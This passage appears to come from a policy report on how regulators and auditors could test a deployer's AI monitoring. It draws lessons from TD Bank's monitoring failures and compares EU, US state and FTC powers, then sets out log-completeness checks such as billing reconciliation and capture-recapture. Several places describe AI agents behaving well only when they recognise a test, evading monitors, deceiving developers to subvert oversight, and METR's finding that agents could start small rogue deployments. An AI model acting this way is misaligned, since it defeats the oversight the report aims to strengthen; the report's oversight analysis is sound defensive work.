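The most detailed record of a detector failing under supervision comes from the case against TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in October 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice said that between 2014 and 2023 the bank's programme against money laundering "appeared adequate on paper", with a qualified officer in charge, written policies and automated monitoring. But from January 2018 to April 2024 the monitoring left out 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or about 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion.

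The gap came from an old decision about what to monitor. After about 2011 the bank did not monitor most cheques, transfers between its own accounts, or any domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries many American salaries and bills. Some of this activity carried little risk, but the bank never systematically reviewed the decision, even after 2012, when it raised its risk rating for domestic transfers largely because nobody monitored them. An executive rejected a staff proposal to start monitoring them, and further attempts in 2019 and 2020 also failed.

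Regulators, auditors and consultants kept finding problems with the monitoring:

- In 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, and FinCEN penalised the bank $37.5 million over a fraud that it had failed to report in time. The OCC also told it to develop procedures for adding new monitoring rules.
- In 2015 the OCC told it to improve the monitoring of high-risk customers.
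- In 2018 the OCC criticised delays in its technology projects, and its internal auditors found that rules about high-risk countries relied on an outdated list.
- In 2020 internal auditors found that it still had no formal procedure for introducing new rules, the problem that the OCC had raised seven years earlier.
- Consultants reported weaknesses in 2018, 2019 and 2021.

The bank added no new rules from at least 2014 to late 2022 and removed at least nine. Managers worked under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", meaning that budgets, including the monitoring budget, should not grow from year to year.

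TD Bank's statements to its supervisor, the OCC, are especially relevant to claims about AI. The bank began offering Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, in 2017, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two existing rules that raised an alert only if a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 in five days. But the bank capped a customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days, so the rules could hardly ever raise an alert on Zelle payments. In July 2021 executives told the OCC that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, but an examiner who asked to see one alert the rules had raised on Zelle payments alone would have learned how little the monitoring could detect. Executives also told the OCC in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the bank was developing new rules for high-risk customers, but it never introduced them.

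TD Bank had also effectively stopped below-threshold sampling by the beginning of 2018. From 2018 to 2022, its staff tested the threshold of only one of about 40 rules. In February 2018, prosecutors reached a settlement with another American bank, partly because that bank had stopped testing its thresholds. A senior TD Bank executive then assured a committee that TD Bank did "a lot of analysis" below each of its own thresholds.

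One laundering network deposited more than $122 million in cash into a single account without triggering an automated alert. The bank had switched off a rule about large cash deposits by businesses in about 2011, intending to adjust it and switch it back on, but left it off until late 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice estimates that the rule would have raised about 161 alerts on that account. Monthly counts of alerts by rule would have shown an examiner that this one was producing none, provided someone had kept a list of every rule the bank was supposed to be running.

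FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion and appointed an independent monitor for four years. The settlement requires an independent review of the whole programme and another of how the bank manages its data. It also requires a look-back, in which a consultant searches old transactions for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported. Examiners had found many of the weaknesses years earlier, so the case is mainly about what to do after detecting a bad monitoring system. A regulator that accepts "in development" as an answer should set a deadline and then test whether the new control works.

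### Planting launderers in synthetic data

A name from the sanctions list is an easy test case because the tester can type it in and knows the right answer. Laundering is harder to imitate because the evidence is a pattern of many payments across several accounts. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes an FCA project that built laundering test cases with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and two companies that specialise in financial crime.

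The team started with anonymised data from real banks and added patterns typical of money laundering. These included payments split to stay below reporting limits, money moved rapidly through many accounts, and funds that returned to where they started. The team then generated synthetic data from the result, using an algorithm that adds controlled randomness to protect privacy. This algorithm generates each transaction independently, so it reproduces sequences over time poorly. To compensate, the team chose suitable synthetic accounts and inserted laundering patterns into them, varying each pattern so that no simple rule would find every instance.

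Standard detection methods then found some patterns in the data more easily than others, as intended. A test cannot distinguish a good detector from a bad one if every detector finds every pattern or none finds any. Designers of planted cases for AI monitors have the same problem when setting the difficulty.

The project was meant to let firms try out new detectors, and supervisors have not yet used the data to grade banks. Gosland and colleagues also identify several ways such a test could mislead. It can contain only laundering methods that experts already know. Firms may tune their detectors to the planted patterns without getting better at finding anything else. The synthetic data also have oddities, such as customers with unusually many accounts, and a detector might respond to these instead of to laundering. The researchers therefore regard synthetic data as a supplement to testing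 on live data. Tests of AI monitors carry the same risk, because a monitor could learn to recognise artificial session records by their style and score well without recognising misconduct.

### American guidance on testing models

From 2011, American supervisors assessed banks' models using SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the OCC developed together. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. SR 26-2 also replaces a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering.

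Under SR 26-2, validation means evaluating whether a model performs as expected, and it has three parts. Reviewers examine whether the design and its assumptions are sound. They compare the model's results with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. They also keep checking performance as products, customers and markets change. The reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. These principles also apply to models from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

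The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", although banks should still decide on suitable controls for them. It also excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Some of the transaction rules that failed at TD Bank could fall into that category. If Pellworth were a bank, the guidance would not cover its refund agent, or its monitor if that were a generative model. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

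In April, the agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners, mainly about generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general, not only for systems more capable than people.

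The OCC (2026) advises examiners to look more at what a system could do if it failed than at how sophisticated it is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Assurance, one of the framework's six parts, involves showing through testing, documentation and internal audit that controls continue to work. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that performance monitoring may cover both average results and rare events that could cause serious harm. That is a sensible aim for a monitor of AI agents, but the framework contains no enforceable standards, so an examiner who asks a bank for evidence of recall cannot point to a figure that the bank should have reached.

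### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outcomes analysis works only if the outcome eventually becomes known. Card fraud usually has a victim who sees an unfamiliar payment and complains. If the bank reverses the payment (a chargeback), it has a record of a fraud that its detector may have missed. After a few months the bank can compare its alerts with the complaints and estimate the detector's recall, although some customers never notice the fraud. Sanctions screening has an official list, so a tester knows in advance which names should raise an alert.

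Money laundering produces much less evidence of this kind, because a customer who launders money won't complain. TD Bank did not report a network that deposited $122 million until law enforcement contacted the bank, 13 months after the network opened its accounts. Laundering is therefore a closer but less encouraging parallel to AI misbehaviour than card fraud is.

At Pellworth, the evidence that later emerges depends on the type of misconduct. An unauthorised payment leaves a gap in the accounts, and an honest customer may report receiving money by mistake. If the agent discloses one customer's data to another, the recipient may or may not tell the firm. A false note that the agent checked someone's identity may never be discovered, because nobody outside Pellworth sees the file. An auditor could use complaints and accounts to check recall for payments, but would need planted cases or a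 manual review of sessions to check it for false notes. Reviewers may also disagree about whether an agent exceeded its instructions, and no official list can settle the matter.

An AI agent may also react to the test by recognising a staged situation and behaving well while it lasts, whereas a name on a sanctions list stays the same whether a customer or an examiner enters it. Criminals do adapt to banks' controls. One launderer tried many banks and moved most of his money through TD Bank because it had the most permissive policies, but he could not tell which of its transactions an examiner would later sample. An agent's reaction matters most when a tester tries to tempt a live agent into misbehaving, and less when the tester puts a finished record of misconduct into the monitoring pipeline, because the agent takes no part. The monitor might still notice that the record is artificial.

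Many of the checks that would have exposed the failures at Starling and TD Bank required no knowledge of who was guilty. An examiner could have found the partial list by counting names, the unmonitored transfers by comparing totals, the useless Zelle rules by checking two thresholds against the payment cap, and the missing cash rule by asking which rules the bank had switched off. These checks would also work on an AI monitor, even for misconduct that has no victim, if the deployer keeps the records and the regulator can see them.

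## What the law lets a regulator inspect, and who does the inspecting

Banking law gives supervisors access to a bank's files, so an examiner could have counted the names in Starling's system or asked TD Bank which rules it had switched off. New York's Part 504 also requires banks to test their detectors. Few organisations that deploy AI face anything comparable. The nearest equivalents are the European Union's AI Act and laws in three American states, and these mostly regulate AI systems and the companies that develop them. A regulator that wants to examine a deployer's monitor will often have to rely on a power that legislators created for another purpose.

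### What the EU's AI Act makes companies record

The AI Act's logging and monitoring duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify when a system may present a risk or change substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market and help the deployer monitor how it operates.

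Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions, cooperate with the authorities, and assign competent people to oversee the system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The law firm CMS explains that Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that the system still complies with the Act.

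Six months of logs is not enough to test a claim about a whole year. Pellworth has 10 million sessions a year. If it kept logs for only the six-month minimum, an auditor who arrived in January could check July to December, but the records of about five million earlier sessions might be gone.

The Act also sets no standard for how well a deployer's monitoring must work. The deployer follows the provider's instructions, so if these require only a weekly check of error messages, that may be enough. Article 12 requires logs of events in the high-risk system, but it does not clearly cover a monitor that the deployer has added. The monitor's scores, the filter's decisions and the reviewers' reasons for closing a case are usually stored in other software. A deployer could keep every log the Act requires and still be unable to show an inspector why nobody escalated a bad session.

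None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the institute's *Article 12*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Even then, Pellworth's agent would probably be exempt, because paying refunds to travellers is not on the list. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, so financial supervisors will still largely oversee their AI monitoring.

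### What European authorities may demand

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products on the market comply with EU law, will enforce most of the duties for high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the provisions on their powers. Providers must give them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to develop and test it, remotely if appropriate. An authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

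These powers suit an authority that wants to know how a provider built a system. But a deployer's session records are not development data, so to see them the authority would have to use its general powers to demand documents and inspect premises, and rely on the deployer's duty to cooperate.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, has wider powers over fewer companies. Under the amended law in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, it alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks. It also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines. But it can supervise a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. The office could therefore supervise a company that develops a model, builds an agent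 on it and uses that agent in Europe, but not a travel agency that buys its agent from someone else.

The AI Office has powers much like a bank examiner's over the companies it supervises. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* lists them. Officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, and question staff. The office can also order a company to provide access to its AI systems, explain them, and retain all the data needed to assess compliance. A retention order could stop a company from deleting session records after six months, and the right to examine data is broad enough to cover alert queues and monitor scores.

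It is less clear whether access to "AI systems" would let officials feed test cases into a monitor, because the Act doesn't settle whether the monitor counts as part of the supervised system.

The office can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company need not answer a simple request, such as one for a recall figure, but it can be fined if it answers with incorrect or misleading information. A formal decision obliges the company to answer, and the company can then also be fined for an incomplete answer.

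Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers, sixteen months before the first high-risk duties apply. Until December 2027, the AI Office can use them to enforce rules that already apply, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, but it can't penalise a company for failing to monitor a high-risk system.

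### Whether powers over models reach the monitor

On the same day, the Commission gained powers over providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Article 91, it may demand documents and information. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models). Before requesting access, the office can question the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. Providers that break the rules or refuse access risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

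The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far that access can go. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but may include source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the provider may not impose technical limits that seriously impede the evaluation.

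If a provider's monitoring runs on the infrastructure that hosts its model, the Commission could argue that it needs to examine the monitor too. Its case would be strongest for the most capable models, whose providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those from the model's use, and report serious incidents. If a provider relied on monitoring to meet those duties, examining the monitor would help show whether it had complied. But the access provisions refer to the model, and the provider could object that the monitor is separate software. The provisions do not cover a monitor that a customer such as Pellworth runs around a model it has bought.

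The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access. This makes sense when testing a model, because it prevents the provider from watching the evaluation. But to test the monitor, the Commission would have to leave the logging on and conceal which sessions were its own, because a planted case that leaves no record can't reach the monitor.

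### Illinois's audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Deployers that don't meet both conditions are exempt, however many agents they run.

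From January 2028, these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If a company promises in its framework to monitor all its internal agents, the auditor has to consider whether it did so, which might lead a cautious company to promise less.

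The company chooses and pays the auditor each year, subject to some conditions:

- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which are the most advanced ones.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
- Payment may not depend on the result.
- The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions.

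The company may restrict how the auditor handles those materials, for example by requiring the auditor to read them on the company's premises or by limiting notes and copies. The auditor could read the results of the company's own monitor tests, but the law does not expressly allow the auditor to run new ones, so an auditor who wants to plant test cases may need the company's consent.

Critics doubted that anyone could do such audits consistently. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that the Senate Republican leader complained that an early draft would have let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could do the audits, but TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification. The House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's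 *IL SB0315*.

TechNet's point about standards matters for monitoring. The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied" with the law, describe material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets this as a shift towards making companies show that their processes work as intended. That may prove right, because audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards. But the law does not expressly require auditors to test controls throughout the year, as in a Type 2 report, or set a minimum recall for monitors. One auditor might test a monitor with hundreds of planted cases, another might check only that a senior manager was responsible for it, and both could reach the same opinion.

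The state may not see everything the auditor finds. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If either office asks for access to the report, the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company could easily cite cybersecurity to remove a list of behaviours that the monitor misses, which is what a regulator would most want to read.

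Another clause exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might sometimes obtain one. But the law gives it no routine way to do so. The company must describe and justify its redactions as far as confidentiality allows, and keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

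### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cover companies of the same size as Illinois's law does but do not require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the three laws' other main duties are similar, including publishing frameworks and reporting serious incidents. According to Wilson Sonsini, all three states also require developers to send the authorities, normally every quarter, summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and prohibit materially false statements about such risks.

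Illinois requires a developer to report within 72 hours if a model deceives it to subvert monitoring, provided this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York also allows 72 hours for serious incidents, and California allows 15 days. But a developer can only report what it knows about, so when a monitor misses deception, fewer incidents are reported.

The ban on false statements has a similar weakness. A state must first find out that a monitoring claim is false, and in Illinois a company can defend a false statement by showing that it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Illinois caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. States can also sue under other laws, as California did against OpenAI in November 2026.

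### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's main consumer protection agency, can treat a monitoring claim as advertising. Under its substantiation rule, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about a product before making it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false and the cost of testing. If a company says that "tests show" something, it must have test results that support the claim.

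Suppose Pellworth advertised to American travellers that it catches 95% of serious misconduct. If it had no evidence for the figure, it would have broken the rule on the day it published the claim, and a favourable test a year later would not change that. The FTC could investigate without measuring the monitor's recall. It could ask what evidence Pellworth had when it made the claim, and then judge whether that evidence covered the whole pipeline and the same types of misconduct as the claim.

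In November 2024 the FTC took action against Evolv Technologies over its claims about the AI-based security scanners it sells to schools and other venues. The FTC alleged that Evolv had deceptively claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. In one school, according to the FTC, the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. After officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, half of the alarms were false. Under the settlement, Evolv may not make unsupported claims about detection or false alarms, and it had to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

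The scanners had the same trade-off between recall and false alarms as an AI monitor. A company that advertises both high recall and few false alarms should have measured both at the setting it uses. Pellworth could truthfully report 99% recall from a test at a threshold of 40 and a 1% false-positive rate from a test at 70, but its monitor could not achieve both at the same threshold.

The rule does not entitle the FTC to inspect companies routinely, or require them to monitor their AI or publish how well the monitoring works. A company that makes no claim does not have to prove anything. Strict enforcement could therefore encourage companies to replace figures with vague assurances, although these can still mislead if customers would reasonably take them as factual claims.

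The FTC is now investigating AI developers. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the subpoenas concerned possible consumer protection violations and that the FTC had sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later in October, Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency had also demanded testimony. These demands could produce internal test results for monitors, but neither report suggests that the FTC has found any monitoring claim to be false.

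### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is covered | Monitoring or logging duty | What the authority can obtain | Power to test a live monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Keep logs for at least six months; monitor operation | Documents, data, inspections; source code as a last resort | Not stated |
| EU AI Office's powers over AI systems | Mainly companies that build systems on their own models, and very large platforms | The same duties, once they apply | Inspections, copies of data, access to systems, retention orders | Unclear |
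| EU rules on general-purpose models | Model providers | For the most capable models, mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents | Information, and access to the model up to employee level | Unclear |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Largest developers | Follow a published risk framework | Redacted audit report, risk summaries, incident reports | Not stated |
| California and New York | Largest developers | Follow a published risk framework | Risk summaries, incident reports | Not stated |
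| FTC | Most businesses that sell to American consumers | None; objective claims need prior evidence | Documents and testimony in an investigation | Not stated |

Only the last row could apply to Pellworth, and only if it sold to Americans. Its auditor could plant 300 cases because Pellworth agreed to the test.

### Auditors whom the company pays

A paid auditor can spend months on one company and bring in specialists whom a regulator could not afford to employ permanently. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Illinois bans payment by results, which removes the most blatant incentive to please the client, but auditors still have an interest in being rehired. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because accountants may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience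 or sufficient independence.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. Illinois has no comparable limit on how long an auditor can serve. A platform may remove confidential information from the public report but, unlike a developer in Illinois, must send the complete report to the regulators.

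These audits cover automated moderation, the software that finds and removes prohibited posts, which closely resembles an AI monitor. Platforms must publish indicators of the software's accuracy and its possible rate of error. If it removes a million posts and human reviewers later restore 20,000, an auditor can confirm from the records that 2% of removals were reversed. But that figure doesn't measure how many prohibited posts the software left up, which could be ten thousand or ten million.

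Estimating that number would take random sampling or planted posts, as it would for an AI monitor. The Digital Services Act requires auditors who cannot examine something to explain why in their report. A law on AI audits should copy this rule, because otherwise a reader might assume that an auditor who approved a company's monitoring had also measured what the monitoring missed.

### Inspectors whom the company invites

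Some of the most detailed outside scrutiny so far has come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator with no legal powers. In early 2026 it examined how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape human control. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what those models could do and how they used and monitored AI internally.

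METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR based this conclusion on its own evaluations, information from the companies, published work and an exercise in which it tested safeguards from inside Anthropic. None of the statutes clearly entitles a regulator to combine all of these sources.

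The companies kept a good deal of control in return. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public being told. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve the final report. This gave METR more independence than it had under some earlier agreements, when certain reports needed company approval.

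METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. These concessions are reasonable for a research group that cannot force companies to take part, but a regulator that relied on the results would have to allow for them.

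The right to leave silently is the most serious problem for drawing conclusions about the whole industry. If eight companies joined such a scheme and the three with the worst monitoring left, the published report would cover only the other five, and readers could not tell that the worst were missing. Nothing in METR's report suggests that this happened in the pilot. A mandatory scheme would rule it out, and a voluntary one could at least publish the names of all participants at the start.

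### State inspectors and appointed experts

State inspectors don't need a company's invitation, and the company can't replace them for being too critical. But it is difficult to find enough people with the right skills. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the most capable models as small, and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a report by Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Wilson Sonsini, the office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these fail.

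Britain's FCA used its own staff to test sanctions screening. Testing behavioural monitoring requires convincing records of an AI agent's misconduct, which are harder to produce than the misspelled names used to test sanctions screening, so regulators of AI will probably need outside help for longer.

European law lets the regulator choose that help. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. It must first consider any ownership, management, staff or resources an expert shares with AI providers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It would therefore have to consider METR's agreements with the four companies, though these would not automatically disqualify METR. The provider can object to an expert, with reasons, but the Commission decides. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can appoint outside auditors and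 recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules.

This arrangement avoids METR's dependence on the companies' goodwill. It also avoids the main weakness of Illinois's audits, since the expert's next appointment depends on the regulator. But the expert still has no clear right to test a live monitor. Legislators could add one. They would have to let inspectors insert finished records of misconduct without telling the reviewers, follow those records through to escalation, and read the monitor's scores and the reviewers' notes. They would also have to make the deployer keep those scores and notes, which the AI Act's logging duties do not clearly require.

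## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

An inspector who has the right to read a monitor's scores and the reviewers' notes still has to decide whether to believe them, because the deployer's own software wrote those records and the deployer has stored them. Before using the records to measure anything else, an auditor should check whether every session reached the monitor, and then whether anyone has changed the records.

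### Starting from someone else's count

Suppose Pellworth's auditor draws 1,000 sessions at random from the monitor's log and checks that each has a score. All 1,000 will have one, because a session enters that log only when the monitor reads it. The result would be the same even if the monitor had read only a tenth of the year's sessions. The auditor therefore has to draw the sample from a list of sessions that the monitoring team did not compile and cannot edit, then check that each one has a score.

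Pellworth's bill from its AI provider is based on such a list. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that all four vendors it examined already record usage for each request and charge based on it. A bill is good evidence because the provider wants to be paid for every request and Pellworth will dispute charges for requests it never made. Bills can still be wrong, and *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes an audit that matches every request the provider accepted to exactly one receipt and then recalculates the charge.

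One session usually involves many requests, so Pellworth's software attaches a session number to each request. The provider's records for the year contain 10 million different session numbers, and the monitor's log contains 9.7 million. The auditor should match individual session numbers rather than compare totals, because totals can agree by accident. A monitor that skipped 300,000 sessions and scored another 300,000 twice would still have produced 10 million scores.

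The comparison should run in both directions. Billed sessions that the monitor never scored are gaps in coverage. Scored sessions that the provider never billed may be harmless tests, or records invented to inflate the coverage figure. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that financial auditors do the same when they check that a company's books include every event and that every event in the books happened.

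Each outside source has gaps of its own, so an auditor may need more than one.

| Source | Who writes it | Sessions it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage and billing records | The AI provider | Those run on another provider's model or through an employee's personal account |
| Network gateway log | The network team or a hosting company | Those that take a route around the gateway |
| Payment and email records | The bank, card processor or mail host | Those in which the agent paid nobody and wrote to nobody |
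| Computing records | The data centre | Small ones, which disappear within the measurement error |

Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's log, which has a valid signature, lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped an entry, or an employee may have been using the agent's account. Zhao says the auditor should call the fourth email "undecidable" and name the record that would have resolved the question.

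One proven violation refutes the claim that every action followed the rules, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no violation went unrecorded. Zhao proves that a company's own records can never provide this evidence if the company is able to leave things out. A company that omitted its improper actions could produce exactly the same records as one that had none, so nobody can tell the two apart from the records alone.

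Billing is much weaker evidence when a developer runs agents on its own models, because the company is billing itself. An auditor could count computing time instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests estimating the total from outside with sensors such as power meters, but says this still poses unsolved technical problems.

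Both reports are mainly about treaties between states, and the method suits large training runs better than agent sessions. If a data centre used 720,000 chip-hours in a month and the outside estimate was accurate to within 5%, as many as 36,000 chip-hours could be missing from the register undetected. That is only enough for a small training run, but agents could use it to process a very large number of refunds.

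### Which sessions are missing

The auditor next sorts Pellworth's sessions by the channel they came through.

| Channel | Sessions billed | Sessions scored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 6,200,000 | 6,200,000 | 100% |
| Mobile app | 3,100,000 | 3,100,000 | 100% |
| Telephone tool, connected part | 400,000 | 400,000 | 100% |
| Telephone tool, unconnected part | 300,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10,000,000 | 9,700,000 | 97% |

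If the monitor had missed 300,000 sessions at random, the loss would matter little, because it would still catch any fault that occurred repeatedly. Suppose a fault in the telephone tool sent 2,000 refunds to the wrong cards. If the losses were random, the monitor would have read about 1,940 of those sessions. If all 2,000 came through the unconnected part, it would have read none, and the fault could continue for years while the firm truthfully reported 97% coverage. TD Bank's unmonitored transactions were also concentrated in whole categories, such as domestic transfers.

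An auditor can tell random losses from concentrated ones without the full table. The unconnected part handles 3% of Pellworth's sessions, so if losses were random, about three in every 100 missing sessions would come from it. If the auditor picks 100 missing sessions and all of them come from there, chance is not a believable explanation. Losses can cluster by date, software version or session length as well as by channel. A table that sorted sessions only by channel would not show that the monitor had failed to read the longest ones.

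### Sequence numbers, test signals and outages

Comparing a year's records with a year's bills may reveal missing sessions only many months later, but sequence numbers can reveal them within minutes. The software that opens each session gives it the next number from a counter, so if the monitor receives sessions 1041, 1042 and 1044, it has missed 1043. The counter has to be at the start of the pipeline, because if the monitor numbered sessions as they arrived, the numbers would have no gaps even when sessions were missing.

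Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used simulated deletions from logs of AI agents' actions to test how well gaps in the numbering reveal lost records. Gaps don't reveal entries lost from the end of a log, so the method also estimated how many of those there were. Its 95% range contained the true number of actions in 94% of runs when entries disappeared independently of one another, but in none when they disappeared in blocks of 12 and almost none when 5% of the actions bypassed the gateway that issued the numbers. An auditor can count the numbered entries missing from the end by reading the last issued number directly from the counter, but this won't reveal actions that never received a number.

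If no single counter covers every action, the overlap between two incomplete logs can help regulators estimate how many actions are missing from both. Suppose one log contains 900 actions, another contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The second log then contains 80% of the actions in the first. If it also contains 80% of all actions, there were 1,000 in total, and 20 are in neither log. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

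Theodoro also tested it on a live system, repeatedly shutting down the programs that forward log entries and restarting them 15 to 45 seconds later. The estimated range contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had data problems, and counting them as failures lowers the success rate to just below the 90% target set in advance. The estimate also depended on a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run. With the forwarded logs alone, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

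Capture-recapture can fail without any visible sign. In another simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end-of-run record could not show. The estimated range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was almost as narrow as before. The method is therefore a fallback for auditors who can't get a complete outside list, and they need to know how the logs lose entries before they rely on it.

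The live system lost records although nobody had programmed it to discard any. With default settings, one forwarding program skipped every line written while it was off, and the software that fed the other stopped retrying a batch after several failed attempts. Pellworth handles about 1,140 sessions an hour, so if its forwarding software did the same, a three-hour outage would lose about 3,400 sessions. That would lower annual coverage by only 0.03 percentage points, so the firm might never notice.

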